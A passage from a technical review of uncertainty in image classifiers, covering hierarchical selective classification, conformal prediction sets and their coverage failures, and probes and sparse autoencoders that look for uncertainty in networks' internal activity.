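As λ grows, accuracy matters more relative to specificity. DARTS repeatedly halves the range of possible values for λ until the accuracy on labelled validation images is close to the target. Deng and colleagues prove that this finds the best rule if the posteriors are known and vary continuously across images.

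Their classifiers were support vector machines, which predate modern deep networks in image recognition. On 1,000 ImageNet categories, the most likely label was correct only 41.5 percent of the time. With a target of 90 percent accuracy, DARTS named one of the finest labels for 28 percent of images, an intermediate category for 55 percent, and the uninformative top node, "entity", for 17 percent. The proportions would differ for a current network, but the trade-off is the same.

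When Deng and colleagues removed five classes, including German shepherds and ambulances, from the training set, DARTS often gave a correct broader category for objects in those classes. A coarse answer can therefore come from a gap in the training data as well as from a poor image.

### Climbing from the most likely label

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, use a simpler rule, which they call Climbing:

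1. Apply temperature scaling to the classifier's scores.
2. Add up the label probabilities to get a probability for every category.
3. Start at the most likely label.
4. Move up to the next category until the probability reaches the threshold.

A hypothetical brain scan illustrates the benefit. A classifier gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. A system that can only name a type or decline to answer would decline, but Climbing can return "malignant" with a combined probability of 0.99.

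They compared Climbing with an older rule, Max-Coverage, which picks the most specific answer above the threshold anywhere in the tree. The two can disagree. Suppose the probabilities are cat 0.30, golden-winged warbler 0.28, blue-winged warbler 0.27 and robin 0.15. At a threshold of 0.29, both rules answer "cat". At 0.5, Max-Coverage switches to "warbler", which has a probability of 0.55, while Climbing moves from "cat" to "animal". If the picture shows a cat, raising the threshold has made Max-Coverage's answer wrong. Raising the threshold never makes a right answer from Climbing wrong, because each new answer includes the previous one. But if the picture shows a warbler, Climbing discards useful information.

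Goren and colleagues measure the specificity of an answer as 1 − log n_v / log N, which is DARTS's reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Warbler" scores 0.5 in the four-label example and "bird" 0.21. They then plot the error rate against average specificity as the threshold changes and take the area under the curve, where lower is better. These are the average areas, multiplied by 1,000:

| Rule | 1,115 ImageNet models | 6 iNat21 models |
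|---|---|---|
| Name the finest label or decline | 42.27 | 13.35 |
| Max-Coverage | 39.99 | 11.96 |
| Climbing | 36.51 | 10.15 |

Climbing the hierarchy improved on the rule without a hierarchy by an average of 15 percent across the ImageNet models and 24 percent across the iNat21 models, which identify species of plants and animals. In one large ImageNet network, a threshold of 0.77 cut the error rate from 13 to 4 percent while average specificity fell from 1 to 0.8. These results show that climbing gives a better trade-off overall. The tests used ordinary validation photographs, so they do not show whether the answers become steadily broader as a photograph gets blurrier.

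Goren and colleagues choose the threshold using a labelled calibration set. For each image, they find the lowest threshold that would have made the answer right. They then sort these values and take the one at the position that matches the target accuracy. With 5,000 calibration images and a target of 99 percent, their method's average accuracy missed the target by 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for DARTS. Its average specificity was 0.40, compared with 0.22 for DARTS. At a target of 90 percent, specificity was almost equal, at 0.87 for their method and 0.88 for DARTS.

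A miss of 0.02 is too small to be typical of a single calibration set. With 5,000 images, chance alone would produce a miss of about 0.1 points at the 99 percent target, so the 0.02 figure probably reflects misses in opposite directions that cancel out. A user who calibrates only once should expect an error of about 0.1 points.

### How split conformal prediction builds a set

Goren and colleagues adapted their threshold method from split conformal prediction, which returns a prediction set, a set of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. With 99 labelled calibration images that played no part in training, and an allowed error rate of 10 percent, the algorithm is:

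1. Give each calibration image a score that is high when its true label fits badly. A common choice is 1 minus the network's probability for the true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the threshold, rounding the position up if it isn't a whole number.
4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

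Suppose the threshold, the 90th smallest score, is 0.65. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.35, so the set for the four-label example contains the two warblers. Raising the threshold to 0.90 adds the robin. At 0.55, even the golden-winged warbler is excluded and the set is empty, although the network still gives warblers most of the probability.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration images and the new image is equally likely. This holds if all 100 are random draws from the same source. Ignoring ties, the score of the new image's true label is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, which is exactly when the true label passes the threshold. Even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, the sets still contain the true label at the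 chosen rate, but they may have to be very large.

*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) describes the split conformal method as the usual one for images but inefficient in its use of labelled data, because each labelled image can be used for training or calibration but not both.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Researchers call the share of prediction sets that contain the true label *coverage*, which differs from the coverage in a risk-coverage curve. The guarantee applies to average coverage, not to any single image. In the four-label example, the network gives the two warblers a combined probability of 0.80, and the guarantee does not raise that to 0.90. If the sets for an easy half of the images always contain the true label, the sets for the harder half can miss it 20 percent of the time and the average will still be 90 percent. The average is also taken over possible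 calibration sets, so the coverage of a threshold calibrated on only 99 images typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points.

The gap between easy and hard images can be much larger in practice. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, used CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, as classifiers. They calibrated on ImageNet photographs with a target of 90 percent and tested on drawings of the same 1,000 categories. Their main score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), is the sum of a label's probability and the probabilities of all labels ranked above it. The four labels above would score 0.42, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.

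Average coverage on the drawings was about 86 percent for all three models, but 10 to 12 percent of the categories had coverage below 70 percent, and the worst had none. The sets contained the true label 97 to 99 percent of the time when the model's top label was right, but only 65 to 75 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they were least reliable when a user most needs to see the alternatives. Raising the coverage target helped little. With a target of 99.9 percent, CLIP's worst category reached only 31 percent, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 categories.

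Separate thresholds for each category can help when the test images resemble the calibration images, but they need labelled examples of every category. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, report that the median species in one large plant dataset has only three images left for calibration. Their method predicts a category's threshold from the classifier's weights, so it needs no calibration images of that category. In one ImageNet category, coverage rose from 66 to 75 percent. Across the categories without calibration images, the lowest coverage rose by 5.8 percentage points (uncertainty interval 0.6 to 11).

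Blur and noise create a more basic problem, because a degraded photograph is not exchangeable with clear ones. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), thresholds calibrated on clear ImageNet photographs gave 87 percent coverage under the mildest noise and 50 percent under the heaviest. A guarantee for blurred images requires calibration on images with the same kind and amount of blur.

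### Prediction sets that fit the tree

An ordinary prediction set can mix labels from anywhere in the hierarchy. In *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) limit how many nodes can be used to describe the set. A set of all warblers needs only the node "warbler", while a set of golden-winged warbler and cat needs two nodes. If only one node is allowed, the set must widen to "animal" to include both.

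The first method answers with a single node in the label hierarchy. During calibration, it starts at the most likely label for each image, climbs until the category includes the true label, and records that category's probability. It uses these probabilities to set a threshold. For a new image, it climbs from the most likely label until the category's probability passes the threshold.

The last step is partly random, because moving up a level can add far more probability than the target requires. Suppose the threshold is 0.85. If "warbler" has a probability of 0.80 and "bird" 0.92, the method returns "warbler" 58 percent of the time and "bird" 42 percent, for an average probability of 0.85. This gives the right coverage over many images, but the same network can give a broad or a narrow answer about the same photograph by chance. When studying a single image, it is better to fix the random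 number or look at both candidate answers.

The second method allows up to r nodes. It goes down the list of labels from the most likely, each time finding the smallest set that includes the labels so far and needs no more than r nodes, and stops when the set has enough probability. Mortier and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets, four of them made up of images, with a target of 90 percent. Every method in this table reached about 90 percent coverage, and the numbers are average set sizes:

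| Image dataset | Labels | No hierarchy | One node | Up to three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 97 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 1.9 | 44.7 | 20.3 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 | 1,000 | 25.5 | 520.9 | 389.7 |

The method in the column without a hierarchy scores each label as 1 minus its probability. It returned an average of 0.9 labels per image on Caltech-101, so some sets were empty. The classifier was right on 90.4 percent of the Caltech-101 images, so the method could reach its target while returning no label for some of them.

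Restricting answers to whole categories makes the sets larger, and this is clearest for the plants. The classifier's probabilities supported sets of about 25 species, but a single category had to include 521 on average. Allowing three categories reduced this only to 390. The single-category method also needed a random choice at its last step. Without it, coverage rose to 100 percent and the average plant set included 999 of the 1,000 species.

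### A price for each node and each label

den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, put a price on broad categories instead of limiting the number of nodes. Among the candidate answers, their method picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost = number of nodes + β · number of finest labels included

A small β favours short answers, and a large β favours specific ones. An answer counts as containing the truth only if one of its nodes contains the true finest-level label.

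The method builds its candidates by cutting the tree at different levels, so that each cut includes every label exactly once. It then keeps the nodes whose probability is high enough. With the earlier requirement of at least 0.35 and β = 0.25, the four-label example gives:

| Nodes at this cut | Nodes that pass | Labels included | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two warbler species, robin, cat | Golden-winged warbler, blue-winged warbler | 2 | 2.50 |
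| Warbler, robin, cat | Warbler | 2 | 1.50 |
| Bird, cat | Bird | 3 | 1.75 |
| Animal | Animal | 4 | 2.00 |

The method returns "warbler". Picking the answer with the lowest penalty after seeing all of them could break the guarantee, since that answer might be the one most likely to omit the true label. To prevent this, den Hengst and colleagues set the threshold using each calibration image's worst score over all the cuts. All the candidates then contain the true label simultaneously at the chosen rate, so the guarantee holds whichever one is picked. In a tree, the worst score always comes from the finest labels, because a category is at least as probable as any label inside it. The threshold is therefore the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

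On ImageNet, they used a network with 79 percent accuracy, a coverage target of 98 percent and β = 0.04:

| Method | Coverage | Nodes in the answer | Finest labels included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction set | 98.1% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Smallest single category containing that set | 98.1% | 1.0 | 344.7 |
| Conformal Structured Prediction (earlier method) | 98.5% | 5.0 | 269.8 |
| Hierarchical Conformal Classification | 98.8% | 3.7 | 85.9 |

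The new method's answer was about a third as long as the ordinary set but included almost eight times as many labels. It had the lowest penalty of the four methods (7.2, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary set), partly because a β of 0.04 penalizes one extra node as much as 25 extra labels. The ImageNet hierarchy was too large for the full search, so this test was limited to one cut at each depth and could have missed answers with lower penalties. In tests on text and music, the answers were also shorter but included more labels.

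People may prefer the shorter answers, but the evidence for this is weak. The authors compared the two kinds of answer themselves and preferred the new one in 71 percent of the ImageNet cases. They acknowledge that the test was biased because they knew which method was theirs.

The cost rule can also favor a broad answer because it is shorter. Suppose the classifier gives 0.50 to the golden-winged warbler, 0.40 to the robin and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. The method must choose between listing the first two species, at a cost of 2 + 2β, and answering "bird", at a cost of 1 + 3β. It answers "bird" whenever β is below 1, even though that includes the blue-winged warbler, which has a probability of only 0.05.

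### When the categories do not match what things look like

A hierarchy built from biology or word meanings may separate things that look alike. Mortier and colleagues give the example of a photograph of *Lotus corniculatus* (bird's-foot trefoil), a yellow wildflower. With up to three nodes of the hierarchy, their method returned the correct species and two other yellow flowers, *Tulipa sylvestris* (wild tulip) and *Ficaria verna* (lesser celandine). With only one node, it returned all 1,000 species, because these similar-looking flowers belong to different plant families and the smallest category containing all three was the whole tree.

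The classifier's support was fairly narrow, and the one-node answer was useless only because the tree had no node for "small yellow flower". Shallow trees make this more likely. The plant hierarchy has only family, genus and species, so a small increase in the required probability can add hundreds of labels to the answer. A tester can detect the problem by comparing the broad answer with an ordinary prediction set for the same image. If the set contains only a few labels, from distant branches, that suggests the problem is in the tree.

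### When the probabilities or the score are poor

Adding up probabilities also adds up their errors. A network that has learned nothing and gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.25 still gives "bird" 0.75, because three of the labels are birds. Before treating a category's probability as evidence, a tester should compare it with the category's share of the labels and check how it changes on unrelated images.

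Confidence that is too high or too low changes the level of the answer. Applying different temperatures to the original example gives:

| Temperature | Warbler | Bird | Answer at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | Warbler |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Bird |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 | Animal |

A badly chosen temperature can therefore make an answer look cautious or precise without any change in the evidence. Overconfidence is harder to notice, because if the model assigns 0.97 to the wrong species, the rule returns that species instead of moving to a broader category.

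Goren and colleagues compared two ways of classifying images with the same CLIP vision encoder. One matched images to category names, and the other used an extra layer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The trained layer improved the trade-off between error and specificity by an average of 45 percent. Both methods used identical embeddings, so the difference came from how they turned those embeddings into probabilities. The trained layer also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

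In conformal prediction, poor scores make the prediction sets larger. On the plant dataset, Mortier and colleagues got sets averaging 25.5 species with the simple score and 44.1 with a randomised version of APS. Both used the same classifier at the same coverage, so the larger sets do not mean that the classifier was less certain. APS also needs probabilities that sum to 1, whereas SigLIP normally scores each category separately. When Sharma and Dutta used those separate scores directly, the sets included nearly every category.

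Sets can also be misleadingly small. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, by Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), describes two images to which a network gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The first answer was right, but the true label of the second image ranked 27th. They also tested a classifier for the 100 everyday categories of CIFAR-100 on photographs of places, for which it had no suitable labels. With RAPS, a version of APS that penalises long sets, the average set grew only from 3.1 to 3.7 labels.

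Their remedy uses the raw scores before softmax, which tend to be lower for unfamiliar images. When the raw scores are low, it lowers the conformal score of every label, so more labels fall below the threshold and enter the set. Combined with APS, it left the average set size for familiar images at about 3.2 labels but raised the average for photographs of places from 6.2 to 86.8. Such a large set is a useful warning that an image is unfamiliar, but it doesn't mean the network found evidence for 87 different objects, because the adjustment lowers the scores of all the labels together.

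## Finding uncertainty in a network's internal activity

Prediction sets and category rules use only a network's output probabilities for each label. Earlier layers may contain more information about the alternatives than the output does, and researchers with access to the weights can look for it. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from another network's internal activity. Probes are easy to train, but researchers disagree about what a successful one proves.

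### How to train a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a vision encoder holds a spread over species when it processes blurred warblers. The procedure is:

1. Choose a target. To find a spread, the target should be a whole distribution, such as the exact posterior from a synthetic task or the shares of human votes. A probe trained to predict the amount of blur will find only blur.
2. Run the images through the model without changing its weights, and save the activity at one layer, for example the average of the patch embeddings.
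3. Split the images into training and test sets, keeping all the copies of a photograph in the same set. Otherwise the probe can recognise the scene and recall its answer.
4. Train the probe to turn the saved activity *h* into label probabilities. A linear probe computes softmax(W*h* + b), and training adjusts only W and b to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target.
5. Compare its results on the test images with those of probes trained on the raw pixels, on an untrained copy of the network, and on simple statistics such as contrast and sharpness.
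6. Repeat this for other layers.

Suppose a layer's activity is only two numbers, which the probe learns to use as scores for the golden-winged and the chestnut-sided warbler. A sharp photograph produces activity (3, 0), which gives the golden-winged warbler a probability of 95 percent. A blurred copy produces (1, 0.6), which lowers that probability to 60 percent. If 62 percent of people chose the golden-winged warbler for the blurred copy, the probe's probabilities are close to the spread of human answers.

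The comparisons in step 5 matter because a large probe, given enough layers and examples, could learn to identify birds from raw pixels. Its success would therefore reveal little about what the encoder has computed. A linear probe's success is more informative because it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

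Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, make the same point about brains. Even the retina contains probabilistic information, because anyone can apply Bayes' rule to its activity. But they say activity represents a distribution only if there is a mapping from activity to distributions and later computations follow the rules of probability under that mapping.

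### Four criteria for representing uncertainty

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) sets out four criteria that neuroscientists use to judge claims that neural activity represents uncertainty. The criteria are matters of degree and apply equally well to artificial networks.

*Sensitivity* means that the activity changes as the uncertainty changes. In one brain-scanning study, people had to find the centre of a cloud of dots, which was harder when the dots were widely scattered. Activity in the early visual cortex rose with the scatter. This result passes the test of sensitivity, but a brain area that responded only to the distance between dots would pass it too.

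*Specificity* means that the activity tracks uncertainty even when a feature that usually accompanies it stays fixed. Lowering the contrast of a striped pattern makes its orientation harder to judge, so activity that only tracks contrast appears to track uncertainty until the researcher varies uncertainty at constant contrast. For the warbler, a researcher could compare two equally blurred photographs, one with the wing patch visible and one with a twig covering it. Activity that represents uncertainty about the species, rather than blur, should differ between them.

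*Invariance* means that the activity stays the same when something irrelevant changes but the uncertainty stays the same. In another study, people sorted objects by shape on some trials and by colour on others, and one neural response tracked the uncertainty about whichever feature mattered on that trial. Similarly, a general signal of uncertainty about species should have the same value for a dark photograph and a blurred one if the species is equally uncertain in both.

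*Functionality* means that the activity affects behaviour. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used scans of the visual cortex to infer uncertainty about a pattern's orientation, and the inferred uncertainty predicted how much people's reports varied. A stricter test is to keep the image fixed and check whether the remaining variation in brain activity predicts behaviour. A trained network has practically no such variation, so the researcher has to change the activity directly and see whether the output changes.

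A probe's accuracy on test images establishes only sensitivity. Specificity and invariance require carefully matched images, and functionality requires an intervention on the network.

### How activity could carry a distribution

Suppose a system estimates how far away a bird is from two cues. The bird's apparent size gives an estimate of 10 metres with a variance of 1, and the haze in front of it gives an estimate of 14 metres with a variance of 4. If both cues have bell-shaped errors and all distances are equally likely beforehand, the posterior has a mean of 10.8 metres and a variance of 0.8.

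In a *probabilistic population code*, the logarithm of the posterior is a weighted sum of the units' activities. Two numbers, 1/variance and mean/variance, specify a bell curve in this format. They are 1 and 10 for the size cue and 0.25 and 3.5 for the haze cue. The system combines the cues by adding the corresponding numbers, which gives 1.25 and 13.5. The combined estimate then has a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and a mean of 13.5/1.25 = 10.8. Stronger activity corresponds to a narrower distribution. Averaging over an unknown quantity is harder in this format because it requires more than addition.

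Haefner and colleagues also describe a population code in which each unit's activity is its average response over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to a golden-winged warbler and 2 to a chestnut-sided one. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it responds with 6.8. One unit's activity is ambiguous, since a sharp picture of a third species might also produce 6.8, but the activity of a large group of units can narrow down the distribution.

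In a *sampling code*, the activity at each moment represents one possibility, and each possibility appears in proportion to its probability. If a bird is 60 percent likely to be a golden-winged warbler and 40 percent likely to be a chestnut-sided warbler, the activity would represent the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. The amount of variation in activity over time or across units represents the uncertainty. A standard image encoder can't sample over time, so a probe trained on one of its layers mainly tests for a population code.

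### Reusing a frozen module with a third cue

A network might learn to encode uncertainty without being designed to. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks from perception research. The inputs were groups of simulated noisy neurons, and each group's reliability depended on a gain that varied from trial to trial. Training used only the correct answers, without probabilities or variances. For tasks with a numerical answer, the loss was the squared error, which is lowest when a network outputs the mean of the posterior. This loss doesn't directly reward a network for tracking the posterior's width.

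The networks nevertheless weighted their cues by reliability and performed close to the optimum. In one test, a network learned from 50 examples in which both cues were equally reliable. Its error on new combinations was 10.9 percent above the optimum, and it adjusted the weights correctly as the cues' reliability ratio varied over a 25-fold range. Models that always gave both cues equal weight did much worse on this kind of task.

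To test whether the hidden layer kept the posterior's width, Orhan and Ma froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues and built it into a larger network that also received a third cue. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three cues.

The bird example shows why the width is needed. The first two cues give 10.8 metres with a variance of 0.8. If a third cue gives 13 metres, also with a variance of 0.8, the best combined estimate is 11.9. But if the first two cues had given 10.8 metres with a variance of 8, the third cue should get ten times their combined weight, and the best estimate would be 12.8. A network that received only 10.8 from the frozen layer couldn't distinguish these two cases.

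The larger networks performed close to the optimum, so the frozen layer must have passed on information about the width. This also worked when the frozen layer came from a different task, in which the network summed the eye's position and an object's position relative to the eye.

Orhan and Ma found that in this second task the width was stored mostly in how many hidden units were active. When inputs were more reliable, fewer units responded, but those units responded more strongly. Across trials, input strength correlated at 0.81 with a measure of how sparse the hidden activity was, and at only 0.09 with its average. In tasks such as deciding whether two signals have the same cause, the width was reflected in the average activity instead.

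One of their remarks weakens the evidence from the frozen layer. They expected the width to be recoverable from hidden activity even when the task doesn't need it, because a few random combinations of the inputs would also preserve it. If so, successfully reusing a frozen layer doesn't show that training produced a representation of uncertainty.

### A network that copies its input passes the same test

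Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, develop this into a full objection. If the frozen layer is replaced with a "copycat" that passes on both original cues unchanged, the larger network receives all three cues and can learn to combine them from scratch. The network performs just as well, although the copycat layer has computed nothing. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term *readout fallacy* for concluding that activity represents a posterior because a decoder can compute the posterior from it.

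They therefore test for two properties. *Sufficiency* means that the posterior can be recovered from the activity, and *minimality* means that the activity holds no more information about the inputs than the posterior requires. With r for the activity, X for the inputs, z for the hidden quantity and I for the amount of information that one variable carries about another, the ideal code is:

r* = the r with the lowest I(X; r) among those with I(z; X | r) ≤ α

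The condition on the right means that once r is known, the inputs add almost no information about z. Suppose each cue puts the bird at 10.8 metres with a variance of 1.6. The posterior then has a mean of 10.8 and a variance of 0.8, the same as with the original pair of cues. A minimal code, unlike a copycat, responds identically to both pairs.

Information of this kind is hard to measure in a network, so Kalburge and Lengyel use probe performance as a substitute. They call the method the *functional information bottleneck*. It distinguishes two forms of representation. In the strong form, the activity contains the posterior and has irreversibly lost all other information from the inputs. In the weak form, other information may remain, but a linear readout can extract the posterior and ignore the rest.

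| Probe | What it tries to recover | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, 512 hidden units | The posterior, divided into about 200 to 300 bins | Sufficiency |
| Linear | The same posterior | The weak form |
| Non-linear, 200 hidden units in the cue tasks | The original inputs | Minimality, which requires this probe to do badly |

They applied these probes to three of Orhan and Ma's tasks: combining two cues, adding two positions, and *Kalman filtering* (tracking a changing quantity from noisy observations). For comparison, they built a copycat and an ideal network whose hidden layer represented the log posterior linearly.

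### What the probes found

In the first two tasks, the networks had 200 hidden units and received two groups of 50 input neurons, each with one of five gains. The probes recovered the posterior fairly well from these networks, but they also recovered the inputs about as well as they did from the copycat. The networks had rearranged their inputs in a way that helped with the task, but they hadn't discarded the information irrelevant to the posterior, so by the strong standard they had no probabilistic representation.

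The posterior for two cues depends on only four quantities, so an ideal network should perform well with as few as four hidden units. But when Kalburge and Lengyel reduced the number of hidden units from 200 to 6, performance got considerably worse.

Kalburge and Lengyel also trained networks on the two lowest gains and tested them on the higher ones. In cue combination especially, the posterior was easy to recover early in training, but the network gradually lost information about the input, including its uncertainty. They conclude that by the end it resembled a "mean-oracle", which uses the correct posterior mean but always the same width. This shows that minimality isn't useful without sufficiency, because a network can also discard information needed to compute the posterior.

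The comparison with the mean-oracle may be slightly off, because the derivation in the paper's appendix swaps the two arguments of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under the probes' loss, the best fixed variance is the ordinary average of the true variances, but the appendix derives their harmonic mean. For two equally common variances of 1 and 4, the average is 2.5 and the harmonic mean is 1.6. The error doesn't affect the comparison with the copycat.

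The weak form did not appear consistently either. In cue combination, a linear probe recovered the posterior from the network, but it could also do so from the copycat, so that result is not evidence for the weak form. When the network had to add two positions, the posterior was easier to read linearly than in the copycat but harder than in the ideal network. However, the gap between the linear and non-linear probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks, so training had not clearly made the posterior more accessible.

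### A task that gives little reason to track uncertainty

In the filtering task, the hidden quantity at each of 40 steps was 0.75 times its previous value plus a random change with a variance of 0.5. The network received a noisy observation at each step. The noise variance was between 0.25 and 1.25 and was constant within each sequence, but it wasn't an input to the network. An optimal filter predicts the next value, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the observation, and further when the noise is low.

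The network had 13 hidden units, and its copycat held the last 13 observations. Probes recovered the posterior considerably less accurately from the trained network than from the copycat or the ideal network, and their accuracy fell as training went on. The trained network had discarded some old observations, but fewer than an optimal filter would. Cutting the hidden layer to five units did not make the network compress its inputs optimally.

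The network failed on sufficiency as well as minimality, but with these settings it had little to gain from tracking its uncertainty. An estimator that always moves halfway towards the new observation, whatever the noise, settles to a root-mean-square error at most about 11 percent above that of an optimal filter given the exact noise level, and under 4 percent above it at four of the five noise levels. A network can therefore do well without representing much about the posterior's width, which weakens what otherwise looks like the strongest result against Orhan and Ma.

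Representing uncertainty was more useful in Orhan and Ma's version of the task, because the reliability of the observations changed at every step and the strength of the input signalled the change. The newer result shows that a network can filter well without representing uncertainty, but it doesn't show what Orhan and Ma's filtering network had learned.

### Should a useful code discard everything else?

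Minimality may seem a strange demand on a vision encoder. An encoder that kept only a posterior over a bird's species could not answer questions about the weather or the twig the bird is sitting on, so a good general encoder has to fail the strong test for any single question. Haefner and colleagues note that a population code restricts only the directions of activity that carry the posterior, leaving activity in other directions free to vary.

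Kalburge and Lengyel accept much of this. They apply minimality to a particular circuit, not to a whole brain or pathway, and they introduce the weak form because it can be unwise to destroy information that a later task may need. The objection is therefore valid against the strong form. It doesn't fully defend Orhan and Ma's claim, because the weak form allows extra information and still didn't emerge consistently.

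The weak form is also limited because it requires a linear readout. Orhan and Ma found uncertainty encoded in the number of active units. A weighted sum of activities may not capture that number well, although the next layer of a network could use it. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only against a linearly readable posterior, and the network could still represent the posterior in another format.

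Neither study used photographs. The dispute is about hidden layers. Orhan and Ma point out that, with enough data and capacity, the outputs of a network trained to choose between categories approach the posterior probabilities of those categories. An ordinary image classifier can therefore output a good posterior even if no hidden layer contains one in a compact form.

For a vision encoder, comparing its activity with a plain copy of the input is more useful than requiring that the activity contain no unnecessary information. If a linear probe predicts the spread of human votes on an image's label much better from the encoder's activity than from the pixels, the encoder has made information about that spread easier to use. If a large non-linear probe does equally well on both, its success reflects information that was already in the image.

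### Detectors trained on wrong answers

Many detectors use a network's hidden activity to predict something other than its uncertainty about the input. HARMONY and FaithSCAN, for example, learn to predict when a vision-language model's answer is wrong. These predictions are useful in practice, but a detector can learn to make them without detecting any uncertainty about the image.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about counting and gets 40 wrong, and 100 questions about colour and gets 5 wrong. A detector that uses only the type of question, and assigns every counting question a higher risk of error, has an AUROC of 0.75. It would give the same score to a counting question about a sharp picture of three birds and one about a blurred picture of a flock.

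A detector can also learn the model's consistent mistakes. If the model confidently labels every black-capped chickadee a warbler, the detector can learn that chickadee-like activity predicts an error, even though the model's support isn't divided between labels. The detector's training data also counts lucky guesses about ambiguous pictures as correct.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a language model's uncertainty can fail to indicate whether its answer is correct. They trained linear probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the internal activity of 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. On questions that invite common misconceptions, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the probes had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97, far better than semantic entropy. On standard questions, they did about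 as well as signals based on the models' outputs. Probes trained on proxies for entropy failed to separate correct from incorrect answers.

Semantic entropy does not detect a misconception that a model repeats consistently, but the model's internal activity may still differ between the true and the false statement. A probe that picks up this difference is better for detecting errors but worse for determining whether the model supports several answers.

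The probes also depended on their training data. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets restored it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. To check whether an error detector has found a general signal of doubt, testers should therefore try it on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Even if it passes, they still need to compare its scores with human votes on images that the model answers equally accurately.

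### Looking for features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what its trainer has asked for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead rewrites the activity as a few active features out of many, without labels, so that a researcher can inspect what turns up. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the original activity *h* from a baseline *b* and a sum of features:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ zⱼ · fⱼ

Each fⱼ is a direction that stays the same for every image, and zⱼ measures how strongly that feature is active in a particular image. Training keeps nearly all the zⱼ at zero. For a blurred warbler, the active features might be one that usually responds to small birds (zⱼ = 2.1), one that responds to blur (1.3), and one that responds to yellow patches (0.4). The autoencoder doesn't label the features, so the researcher has to work out what each one means, usually from the images that activate it most.

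Such features are easy to misread as uncertainty. The blur feature is evidence about the picture's quality, not about which species the model is considering. If features for two warbler species are active together, the picture may show two birds. The relative strength of the two features is better evidence of graded uncertainty if it shifts as a single bird becomes clearer and if changing it alters the model's answer.

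*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses this tool to study the difference between doubt and error in language models. Its subtitle refers to a "functional dissociation" between the two, which generally means that changing some features affects a model's uncertainty without affecting its correctness, or the reverse. Such a dissociation would be another reason not to use an error detector as a measure of doubt, although a result from text alone can't establish that vision encoders are organised in the same way.

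A single feature may capture only a small part of what a probe can read. Cho and colleagues report that individual features from existing autoencoders explained less than 6 percent of the variance in their task, and that correctness was easiest to read from a combination of two to eight directions.

### Changing features in a neutrino detector's model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) shows how to go from finding a feature to testing its function. The paper studies PolarBERT, a network that turns each simulated event in the IceCube telescope into a summary of 256 numbers. IceCube uses light sensors buried in Antarctic ice to record the flashes that particles called neutrinos can cause. A small network called the direction head uses PolarBERT's summary to estimate where the neutrino came from.

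A sparse autoencoder encoded the summary using 1,024 possible features, of which 16 were active on average. Replacing the summary with a version rebuilt from these features changed the estimated direction by only 0.65 degrees, so the features kept nearly all the information the direction head used.

One feature responded to bright events with little unreliable signal, and separated them from dim, unreliable ones with an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers matched the events for brightness, number of light pulses and other properties, the lowest AUROC was 0.79. Most candidate features failed such checks, but this one passed and was fairly robust. Similar features appeared in all four autoencoders the researchers trained from different random starting points, and passed the same checks in three. A feature for unreliable signals passed the checks in only one.

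The researchers then set the bright-and-clean feature to zero and passed the altered summary to the direction head. This raised the direction error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features that were active equally often. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimate by about 56 degrees. The network had represented how good the event was, but the direction head barely used that information.

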